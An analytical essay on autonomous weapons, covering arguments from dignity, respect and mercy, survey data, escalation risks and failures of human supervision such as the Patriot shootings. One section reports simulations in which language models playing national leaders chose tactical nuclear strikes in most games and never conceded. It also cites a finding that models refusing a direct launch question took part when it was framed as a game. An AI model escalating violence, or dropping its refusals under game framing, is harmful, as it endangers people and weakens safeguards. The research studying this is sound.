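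Pop, writing on the ICRC's blog, considers two other meanings of dignity. If dignity comes from our capacity to direct our own lives, any weapon that kills people violates it. If dignity is a high rank that everyone now shares, being killed by something of lower rank could be an insult, though she notes that opponents of autonomous weapons don't argue this. The argument would be poor anyway, since it would make death by a mine more insulting than death by a drone. Saxton objects that war generally compromises dignity and that a weapon's autonomy alone doesn't violate it. He opposes a ban but wants people to keep enough control to remain accountable.

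Sharkey wants a ban but accepts much of this. She thinks that autonomous weapons offend against dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that people disagree too much about what "dignity" means for a ban to rest on it. She finds the technical objections more convincing.

Those who appeal to dignity can reply that their objection doesn't depend on autonomous weapons being unique. If a mine wrongs its victim in the same way, that is a reason to object to mines. Leveringhaus thinks this reply leads too far, because either all the accepted forms of killing that resemble autonomous killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does. But someone could hold that the gunner's shell is acceptable because he decides on this particular attack at the time, while nobody makes a comparable decision when the mine or the drone kills. They would have to give up mines but not artillery,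 and they would also have to explain why the timing of the decision matters to the sentry, which appealing to dignity doesn't do by itself.

### Respect between enemies

Sparrow gives a more definite account of what we owe an enemy. In *Robots and respect*, he builds on Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we have a relationship with the people we attack, and that something about them must justify what we do to them. This helps explain the rule of distinction. An attacker can justify shooting at the sentry by pointing to the part he plays in the fighting, but could offer the sentry's daughter no similar justification for shooting at her. Sparrow's further premise is that a machine can't have this kind of relationship with anyone. So killing by a machine lacks the respect that even enemies owe each other.

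Sparrow recognizes that a lot depends on that "if". If the drone is only the means by which the officer kills, the relationship that matters is between the officer and the sentry, and it looks much like the gunner's. At present the drone does seem to be only a means, for the same reason that it doesn't excuse the people behind it. Critics can't easily treat the officer as the killer when they assign responsibility and the machine as the killer when they discuss respect.

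Sparrow argues that even if the drone is only a means, using it may express disrespect, because which acts express respect is largely a matter of convention. Spitting on a dead soldier is an insult only because people understand it as one, but it is still wrong. He thinks this weaker version of his argument is enough to justify prohibiting the weapons.

Killing someone with an autonomous drone might wrong them for as long as, by convention, it expresses contempt. But if most soldiers came to regard autonomous drones as they regard artillery, using one would no longer express contempt. This fallback argument therefore depends partly on how the public regards these weapons, which researchers could investigate.

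### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two further objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). One is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, which may require moral imagination or an ability to see that something matters. They think machines can't have such abilities. But machines now learn from examples, so even if morality is not a list of rules, a machine might learn to give the answers a good judge would give. In any case, this objection is mainly a reason to doubt that anyone could build the perfect weapon.

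Their other objection grants that the weapon could match or beat a human's choices:

1. A decision to kill is morally deficient unless whoever makes it acts for the right reasons.
2. A machine doesn't act for reasons at all.
3. So a machine's decision to kill is morally deficient, even when a good person would have done exactly the same.

This argument handles the case of the conscript better than the others do. He killed a lawful target on lawful orders, but out of hatred. The first premise explains why an army that knew his motives would have good reason to keep him away from the front.

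But the drone has no reasons, rather than bad ones like the conscript's. If the sentry could choose who or what killed him, it isn't obvious that he should prefer the man who despised him. The officer who launched the drone also had good reasons, perhaps to protect a convoy from an imminent ambush. A gunner's shell doesn't act for reasons either, and nobody objects, because the gunner does. Purves and his co-authors need to show that choosing which soldier dies is a separate decision from launching the drone and needs its own reasons.

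A critic could also reject the first premise and say that we owe our enemies a certain kind of conduct, whatever our motives. On this view, the weapon need only behave as a responsible combatant would. The conscript's hatred shows that he is a bad man, but it doesn't change what he did to the sentry. Many philosophers distinguish judging an act from judging the person who does it.

The best reply is that motives affect what somebody would do in other circumstances. A soldier who kills only because he must will stop once he no longer has to, even in a situation his orders don't cover. This is a good reason to want decent soldiers, and to be nervous about machines that have behaved well only in tests. But the reply concerns the risk to other people on other occasions, so it doesn't show that the perfect drone wronged this sentry.

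### The freedom not to fire

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell went out to shoot at fascists. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature. Michael Walzer retells this and similar stories in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and points out that in every case the rules of war would have allowed the soldiers to fire.

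Leveringhaus builds his own argument on this freedom:

1. It is often morally better not to kill an enemy, even when killing him is permissible.
2. A person who is about to fire can still decide not to.
3. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a target, it carries out its programming, and nobody can revise the decision.
4. So replacing the person with the weapon removes something of moral value.

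Soldiers have often refused to engage the enemy even under orders, so replacing them with machines would remove a real chance that the victim is spared. Heyns makes a similar point about attacks that are lawful but terrible. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life.

Kevin Jon Heller objects that we must also count the times soldiers show no compassion and deliberately kill civilians. The freedom that let Orwell spare the running man also lets a conscript act on his hatred, and a machine would remove both possibilities. So the argument needs a further claim, either that the mercy outweighs the cruelty or that the freedom has value however people use it.

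Some weapons already leave little room for mercy. A bomber pilot at 15,000 feet can't see the details about a person that might move him to spare them. Leveringhaus answers that the pilot must still press the button and could refuse. He accepts that an operator's chance of overriding a supervised weapon may be vanishingly small, and says that such weapons are then more troubling than people think. Like the pilot, the gunner can refuse to fire, but he can't respond to anything about the sentry, and he has no further say while the shell is in the air. The equivalent period is two hours for the drone and all winter for the mine.

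A more serious limitation is that the sentry has no right to mercy. Leveringhaus accepts this because he thinks an enemy soldier has no moral claim against the other side not to be killed. The argument therefore shows that the world loses something when the drone replaces a person, but not that killing the sentry with a drone wrongs him. The loss would also be worth accepting if autonomous weapons saved enough lives, though Leveringhaus thinks their defenders must prove that they would save many.

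Here is how the four deaths compare:

| | Shell | Mine | Conscript | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can whoever or whatever picks him out appreciate his life? | Nobody picks him out | No | Yes, but he doesn't | No |
| Does the killing respect him as an enemy? | Arguably | Doubtful | No | Disputed |
| Are there good reasons behind it? | The gunner's | The engineers', months earlier | No, only hatred | The officer's, not the machine's |
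| Who could still spare him, and until when? | The gunner, until he fires | The engineers, until they leave | The conscript, until he pulls the trigger | The officer, until launch |

The conscript does badly on respect and on reasons, but is the most likely to show mercy. Anyone who thinks the sentry would be better off facing the conscript than the drone must therefore give great weight to the chance of mercy. The mine is similar to the drone on these criteria, or worse.

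### Choice without compassion

Shany and Shereshevsky adopt Leveringhaus's idea but rely less on pity and more on the value of choice itself. A soldier may hold his fire out of compassion, principle or a whim he can't explain, and in each case the war departs from its expected course. They connect this with dignity through the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. In their view, it matters to both sides that the outcome isn't fixed in advance, because the soldier keeps his humanity by being able to refuse, and the person he is aiming at can hope to be spared.

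This version of the argument avoids Heller's objection because it no longer depends on whether soldiers are kinder than machines. It also puts more emphasis on the victim than Leveringhaus does, because the victim loses a kind of hope.

But it is hard to say what that hope requires. Suppose the designers make the drone spare one lawful target in twenty at random. The sentry now has a better chance of being spared than he would have had with the conscript, and nobody can say beforehand whether he will live. If that uncertainty were all that mattered, random selection would be enough. Shany and Shereshevsky discuss a related case, a machine that imitates human restraint, and concede that it would weaken part of their argument, though they add that even this restraint would follow a program. This suggests that they really value the possibility that a *person* might spare him, and the argument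 would be clearer if it began there.

They also exaggerate in calling the outcome predetermined. The officer chose to launch the drone and could have kept it on the ground. Leveringhaus also complains that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable. The sentry's hope depends on what he believes is flying above him. If he wrongly thinks that a person is watching through the drone's camera, he has as much hope as he would under a remotely piloted one.

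Shany and Shereshevsky, like Leveringhaus, don't claim that their argument is always decisive. Other considerations could override it, particularly if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the harm that wars do.

The arguments from mercy and choice best explain why people might mind the drone more than the conscript, but neither shows that the sentry was denied anything he had a right to. Sparrow's argument would show this if the machine were really the killer, or if people generally understood such killing as an expression of contempt.

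### The Martens clause

The law allows for moral reactions of this kind. Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, proposed a clause for cases the treaties had not foreseen. The modern version, in Additional Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". So a weapon isn't lawful merely because no treaty mentions it.

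Some lawyers want to use the clause against autonomous weapons. Amanda Sharkey cites Bhuta, Beck and Geiss, who trace a principle of human dignity partly to the clause and argue that letting machines make life-and-death decisions compromises each individual's value as a subject of law. Shany and Shereshevsky are more cautious. They think it is difficult to maintain that existing law prohibits these weapons, but they suggest the law may have a gap, which the principle of humanity could fill by requiring human control.

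Lawyers disagree about whether the clause creates obligations by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. Shany and Shereshevsky describe a discouraging precedent. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that relied on the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue that attackers must use the least harmful means available, even against lawful targets. Important states and commentators largely rejected it.

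They think their own proposal has a better foundation, because nobody disputes that the law leaves soldiers free to spare lawful targets. But a commander who never launches the drone also uses that freedom. Concluding that somebody must be able to hold back at the last moment requires a further argument, which states that want these weapons will dispute.

A separate problem with appealing to public conscience is how to find out what it dictates. Opinion surveys are an obvious place to look.

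### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran it between late January and early March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to using a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

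These are the average answers in five of the countries:

| | Analysing satellite images | Identifying air-strike targets | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
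| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, so people do seem to care about human control over killing. But this is far from general revulsion, since the system's average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom.

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. People agreed strongly that machines should never decide life and death without human control, but gave a lukewarm rating to a machine that apparently does so. The question's wording may explain part of this. It described a *defence* system, which sounds more like Iron Dome than a drone hunting a sentry, and "enemy units" could mean tanks. Some respondents may also have assumed that a person had set the system's limits. Jungherr and colleagues expect people who object on principle to react more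 strongly to an offensive weapon.

They also found that, across all six uses, principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted a person's support (a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where 0 means no association), while belief that AI benefits society predicted it strongly (0.63). In an unplanned analysis of the fully autonomous system alone, principled opposition predicted lower support (−0.17), but belief in AI's benefits was still a stronger predictor (0.74). Many people seem to judge even this weapon partly by what they think of AI in general.

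Many respondents had no settled view. They could say they were unable to judge, and about a third of the French sample and nearly a quarter of the British sample did not rate the autonomous system.

No survey could settle whether the drone wrongs the sentry. Most people in many societies once accepted slavery, and it still wronged the slaves. Public opinion matters more directly to two of the claims above. If the Martens clause gives legal weight to public conscience, lawyers need some evidence of what the public thinks, though a quick rating on a seven-point scale is less than a considered moral conviction. If Sparrow is right that respect is partly conventional, it also matters whether people understand killing by machine as an insult.

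The survey gives only indirect evidence about that, because respondents judged whether such a system was appropriate for a military to use. They were considering it from the side of the army that owns it, and nobody asked how they would feel if an enemy used it to kill their son. The sample also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, so it provides little evidence of what people think in places where soldiers already live under armed drones.

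## What automated killing would do to war, crises and political power

Whether or not the drone on the ridge wrongs the sentry, armies' use of such drones could lead to more wars, more dangerous crises, or rulers whom nobody can overthrow. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish *narrow* consequences, which occur on the battlefield, from *wide* ones, which affect peace and security between states. Arkin's claim that robots could fight more lawfully than soldiers is about narrow consequences. Even if he is right, a weapon that halves the deaths in each war increases total deaths if it more than doubles the number of wars.

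The arguments about wider consequences are largely forecasts, and each depends on a series of steps, any of which could fail to happen. Some of the predicted consequences stem from weapons being remote or cheap, so banning autonomy would not prevent them.

### Fewer coffins, more wars

The best-known chain has four steps:

1. Machines take the place of soldiers.
2. Fewer of the attacker's soldiers die.
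3. Voters and parliaments object less to going to war.
4. Governments start wars that they would otherwise have avoided.

Austria made this argument at the CCW talks in 2014. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that it holds even if the weapons don't increase civilian casualties and humans make the lethal decisions. The paper adds that an enemy who can't kill the attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism.

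Amoroso and Tamburrini support the third step by pointing to 2013, when the American and British governments gave up plans to attack Syria in the face of public and parliamentary disapproval. But those plans were for strikes from the air and sea, which would have put few Western troops at risk, so the public can evidently object to a war for reasons other than danger to its own troops.

Remotely piloted drones already keep pilots out of danger, so they offer a partial test of the chain. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

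Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the presence of a crew explains such differences. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them thirty minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three read that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

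None of the four drone teams proposed a military strike, while all three teams with crewed aircraft did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have chosen to strike regardless of the aircraft, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

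These experiments start after a drone has gone down, so they don't test how readily leaders send drones. In a later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones encourage leaders to use force but argues that the resulting clashes are less likely to grow into wider wars. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* gives a recent example. NATO countries typically try to shoot down the drones that Russia flies into their territory, but nobody tried to shoot down the three Russian fighter jets that entered Estonian airspace in September 2025.

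So drones may make clashes more common but each clash less likely to become a war. If they triple the number of clashes and halve the chance that each becomes a war, there will be 50% more wars, but if they cut that chance to a quarter, there will be 25% fewer. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which case is closer to the truth. The fourth step is the weakest because using force more often does not necessarily lead to more wars.

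All of this evidence is about remotely piloted aircraft. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), remote weapons also spare the attacker's soldiers, but an army can use only so many of them because they need operators and can be jammed. Autonomy would remove those limits and so might strengthen the temptation. It is less clear that autonomy would preserve the restraint, because Lin-Greenberg's teams had lost only a machine, and a country whose sailors had just been killed by one might be much angrier.

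### Machines that react to machines

If two rival navies sent autonomous boats to patrol the same strait, one boat might swerve to avoid a fishing net, and the other side's software might classify the turn as an attack and fire. Every boat within range could then join in. The two admirals might not learn of the battle until ninety seconds later, and each would believe that the other side had started it.

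CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the fear of such "flash wars". The navies can't rule one out by testing, because neither will show the other its software. Amanda Sharkey summarizes Noel Sharkey's warning that opposing algorithms could interact unpredictably.

In a war game run by the American research institute RAND and reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. This is worrying because it suggests that commanders might loosen their control during a crisis, when a mistake would matter most. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down.

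A war game can show that an outcome is plausible but not how likely it is. In this one, the doubtful step is the escalation from battle to war. People are back in charge after ninety seconds, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that they may let the matter drop if only boats have sunk. RAND's own researchers have since published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

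Stability between nuclear powers depends heavily on whether each could still retaliate after a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this ability as more fundamental than the speed of AI or the accidents it might cause. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that large, fast swarms could destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could use them, which would reward whoever attacked first. To succeed, though, a swarm would have to find nearly all of those weapons at about the same time, including any on submarines. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that autonomous forces could instead improve stability by narrowing the gap between nuclear powers and making them rely less on nuclear weapons.

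### Language models that never back down

Recent simulations have tested a different kind of automation, in which software makes the leaders' decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

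Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in only 17% of its open-ended games, but in every game with a time limit. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

Payne also built accidents into the game. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and informed only that model. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated an already extreme choice to that level.

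These results are weak evidence about autonomous weapons, which don't decide national strategy. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Models may also behave differently when a decision is presented as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which reports a similar test, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the decision was a move in an academic game. Payne's results matter more for software that advises commanders. If it never suggests a concession, it could make a crisis worse even if a human makes every decision.

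### One fault in ten thousand weapons

Weapons that share software can all make the same mistake, while soldiers' mistakes involve one person or, at worst, one unit at a time.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of 10,000 soldiers has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of firing on the wrong people. If their mistakes are independent, there will be about ten such shootings a day, and a day with a hundred is practically impossible. Now suppose that 10,000 drones share a fault, and that on one day in 1,000 something triggers it in all of them. The average is still ten wrong attacks a day, but all 10,000 happen on the same day and the other 999 days have none. The drones and the soldiers would look equally safe in a test that measured only the average error rate.

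The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that whatever causes one weapon to make a mistake will affect every weapon at once. The rain that made a white sheet look like camouflage netting fell on one valley, and drones elsewhere would have worked normally. The army would have had time to ground them if it noticed the mistake and could still contact them. But a faulty software update could affect the whole fleet on the same morning, and an enemy who found a way to deceive one drone could deceive the others the same way.

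An army can reduce the danger by installing each update on a few weapons first, using more than one recognition program and limiting how many weapons it launches together. An army that is losing a war may be tempted to skip these ordinary engineering precautions. Soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent either, since a false rumour or a criminal order can spread through a battalion. But some soldiers may doubt the rumour, whereas identical programs given identical data will usually reach the same answer.

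### Killing on a large scale with few people

An organisation that wants to kill thousands of people one by one normally needs many people willing to kill. Remotely piloted drones lower that number but still need pilots. If each flight takes half an hour, ten pilots need fifty hours to fly a thousand armed drones, and the police may find the pilots before they finish. Ten people could launch a thousand autonomous drones at once.

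*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that cheap swarms could do this for terrorist groups as well as armies. Such a group would first have to build the weapons or get them from somebody who sells, gives away or loses them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, and say the specifications of at least 14 models suggest they could find and attack individual people by themselves. About 100 countries now have military drones of some kind, according to MIT News.

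The hardest part for a small group would be getting enough drones. It would have to buy or make a thousand of them, fit them with explosives and make the recognition software work, all without attracting attention. A group that could do this could probably also build a large truck bomb, which needs no software. A swarm would be worse than a truck bomb mainly because it could chase people who ran away and pick out a particular kind of victim.

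The two papers disagree about whether anyone can stop the spread. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think restricting hardware and software would be futile, because so much of it has civilian uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini think a treaty or a Security Council resolution could keep the weapons out of the wrong hands. Both may be partly right, since controls can't do much about cameras, computer chips and published algorithms but could make it harder to buy finished weapons by the thousand. A rule that only governed how armies use their own weapons wouldn't stop a terrorist, though it might reduce the number of weapons available to steal.

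### Soldiers who might refuse

A ruler who wants protesters shot needs people to do it, and they sometimes refuse. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people. The lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, argues that soldiers in a war may also abandon a ruthless leader once they see that his cause is unjust, a risk he doesn't face with programmed weapons.

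Suppose a ruler needs 300 soldiers to clear a crowd from a square. Some have relatives in the crowd, and if a few dozen lower their rifles, others may follow. With autonomous weapons, the ruler might need only ten technicians to load, program and launch them. Those ten can still refuse, so some check on the ruler remains, but the ruler can find ten fanatics much more easily than 300, pay them well and house their families in the palace compound.

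This argument relies heavily on soldiers being willing to refuse. Many have fired when ordered to, and a dictator can already recruit foreign mercenaries or a loyal guard. Autonomous weapons would make the most difference to a ruler whose army is wavering, which is when refusal matters most. Of the arguments in this group, this one depends most on removing the operator, because a remote pilot who watches the crowd on a screen can still refuse to fire.

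Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that with fewer soldiers present, fewer people could report a war crime, and an army could more easily hide what it has done from the public and even from its own government.

### The duty to protect one's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders have a duty not to expose their soldiers to lethal risk unless doing so achieves something that safer means would not. For example, an army that owns a bomb-disposal robot shouldn't send a sergeant to cut the wires by hand. Strawser applied the principle to remotely piloted aircraft and concluded that if a drone can do a job as well and as justly as a crewed plane, the army must use the drone.

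The duty, like Arkin's point about self-preservation, supports autonomy only if removing the operator protects somebody. For example, a soldier who flies small drones from a cellar near the front is in danger, and a weapon that found its own targets might let that soldier stay further back.

Strawser's duty also makes the argument about coffins uncomfortable, because that argument relies on danger to soldiers to restrain their government. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend keeping a significant human presence on the battlefield, partly for this reason. A soldier's parents could reasonably ask why their daughter should be at risk to make politicians careful, when a law requiring a parliamentary vote before any attack might do the same. Supporters would have to reply that such laws are too easy to evade, and that more people would die in the extra wars.

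The duty applies only if the safer means is otherwise just, so citing it doesn't rebut the claim that autonomous weapons wrong their victims. It also doesn't permit an army to protect its soldiers by moving the risk onto foreign civilians.

### Speed, jamming and rivals who don't hold back

Some attacks arrive too quickly for a person to respond. This is a good reason to automate defences against missiles and rockets, but a much weaker reason to automate attacks on people. If one side's weapons react faster, the other side also has less time to think and may speed up its own weapons in response.

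Jamming is a harder problem for critics. A drone that loses its link can still fly on to the target its pilot chose, as many do in Ukraine. Russia's Lancet uses an onboard computer to track targets, and Ukraine's former commander-in-chief described it as particularly difficult to defend against, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. But if a rocket launcher moves after the link is lost, it may escape a drone that can't search for it and then fire at a town. Critics should admit that restraint in such a case leads to deaths on the defender's side.

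The final argument is about competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the question of whether it is ethical, even for people who oppose autonomous weapons, to forgo them while others build them. Suppose two rivals each rank the possible outcomes this way, from best to worst: only they have the weapons, neither side does, both do, only the other side does. Each is then better off building them whatever the other does, but if both build them, both are worse off than if neither had.

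States face a prisoner's dilemma over fully automated weapons. Each has a good reason not to give them up alone, and an equally good reason to want an agreement. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, because two drones that look identical can differ only in a software setting that determines whether a person must approve a strike.

The rivals may also have misjudged their preferences. A state can respond to autonomous drones with jammers, guns and nets without copying them, and unreliable weapons may be a burden to their owners. The argument for copying a rival's autonomous weapons is most convincing where numbers decide battles, because an army that needs a pilot for every drone will run out of pilots long before a rival that doesn't. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and his colleagues at RAND (2026) advise the American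 military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, among other things.

### If a person approved every strike

Suppose that every army accepted a rule that a person must approve each strike. The rule would affect the harms very differently:

| Harm | Does it depend on autonomy? | If a person approves every strike |
|---|---|---|
| Wars become easier to start | No, remote weapons are enough | Mostly remains |
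| Opposing weapons escalate by accident | Largely, because of their speed | Shrinks, though people can still misread each other |
| One fault repeats across a fleet | Partly, since any shared software can fail | Shrinks only as far as people notice the errors |
| A few people kill on a large scale | Largely, because remote weapons need pilots | Shrinks for armies, remains for terrorists who ignore the rule |
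| Swarms threaten nuclear forces | Partly, because large swarms are hard to pilot | Remains if people can approve a mass attack in advance |
| Rulers no longer need obedient soldiers | Largely | Remains if the ruler picks a few loyal approvers |

Similarly, Amoroso and Tamburrini think the spread of these weapons is likely to be destabilising, however much control people have over their lethal uses. They would therefore restrict some weapons that threaten peace even if those weapons never attack people. A rule requiring people to approve lethal strikes wouldn't cover such weapons.

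But approval takes time and people, so the rule would help even if the officers' judgement added little. If a trained officer needs two minutes for each strike, a thousand strikes take more than 33 hours of work. A government that wanted to carry them all out within an hour would need at least 34 officers, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist.

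## Whether a person who approves or supervises strikes really decides

An officer can refuse a strike only if he knows that he is about to order one. In early April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an officer serving as tactical director for several batteries of Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, set off a missile without meaning to. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile, and he ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The reported ballistic missile was a false track caused by radar interference. The Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

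This account comes from Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). A person gave the order that led to the launch, but nobody decided to fire. Anyone who wants a human to approve each strike presumably wants that person to decide whether to fire, not just to give an order that leads to a launch.

People can approve a strike without really deciding on it. They may accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias), or stop paying attention after hours in which nothing happens. They may have too little time or information to recognise a mistake. Their superiors may expect them to approve.

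### The Patriot shootings

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot missile system fires only if its crew authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it, so the crew is on the loop rather than in it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, described the crew's power to intervene as a "man-in-the-loop" override.

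American Patriot units fired on eleven occasions during the invasion, destroying ballistic missiles in nine and friendly aircraft in two. The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which the system misidentified as a missile that homes in on radars. Both crew members died. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. A Patriot unit shot down the second aircraft, an F/A-18, with this safeguard in place.

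Noel Sharkey uses these shootings to show the danger of quick vetoes, but lack of time was only part of the problem, because an extra minute would not have helped much if the crew still trusted the system. An earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), traced the failures to decisions made over two decades. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training, which consisted largely of rote drills, did not include this information. The army often put inexperienced people in key posts, and the culture of the Patriot units encouraged "trusting the system without question".

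Long monitoring made things worse. The general who asked for the study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how a crew could be alert at the right moment.

The two shootings show that a crew can have the formal power to stop a weapon without the knowledge or habits needed to use that power. They can't show how often supervision fails, and Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had been warning against the automatic mode since the early 1990s. Switching the automation off would not have been enough, because, as Hawley accepts, ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each engagement themselves.

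Distrusting a machine can be as deadly as trusting it too much. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Psychologists call such distrust *algorithm aversion*. A good reviewer has to avoid both errors, so it isn't enough to train people to be suspicious of machines.

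### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice about a military target. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised on five pictures, then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more, in which some features were partly or wholly hidden.

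In most rounds, participants then received advice from an adviser that the survey described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people confident in the technology before they understand its limits. This is a concern for any army that gives its reviewers only a short introductory course before they start work.

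But switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would have given 2.5, so taking advice may have been sensible. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how much people rely on an adviser than of whether they rely on it too much.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong advice from the AI an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been well tested. They switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that it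 had been and 4.6% when not told this, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training works. The cadets had scored 77% in practice against the public's 52%, took the test three years later, and knew more about AI. The analysis adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but it could not adjust for every other difference between West Point cadets and the public. The survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, so it doesn't show how they would perform after many hours on watch. It also tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

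### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) raised the simulated stakes by showing participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and asking them to treat the task as seriously as possible. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. They were shown one photograph again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.

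A robot then agreed or disagreed with each participant's answer. It had told the participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
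| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants ended up doing worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference, and people changed their answers 65% of the time even when it was a plain machine that gave its advice in a text box.

Encouragingly, though, people were more likely to keep a correct answer than an incorrect one, and less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Those who kept their answer had also been more confident in it from the start than those who changed it, at about 66 out of 100 against about 50.

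The participants were not soldiers, and the task was a memory test that is nothing like real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues say themselves. Participants could not look at the marked photograph again and were not told whether their earlier answers had been right. Their memory was faint and their partner seemed competent, so it was not foolish to give way. But a reviewer who has only a blurred image and a confident recommendation is in much the same position. The experiment is better evidence about how people act when they can't check a recommendation than about how gullible people are in general.

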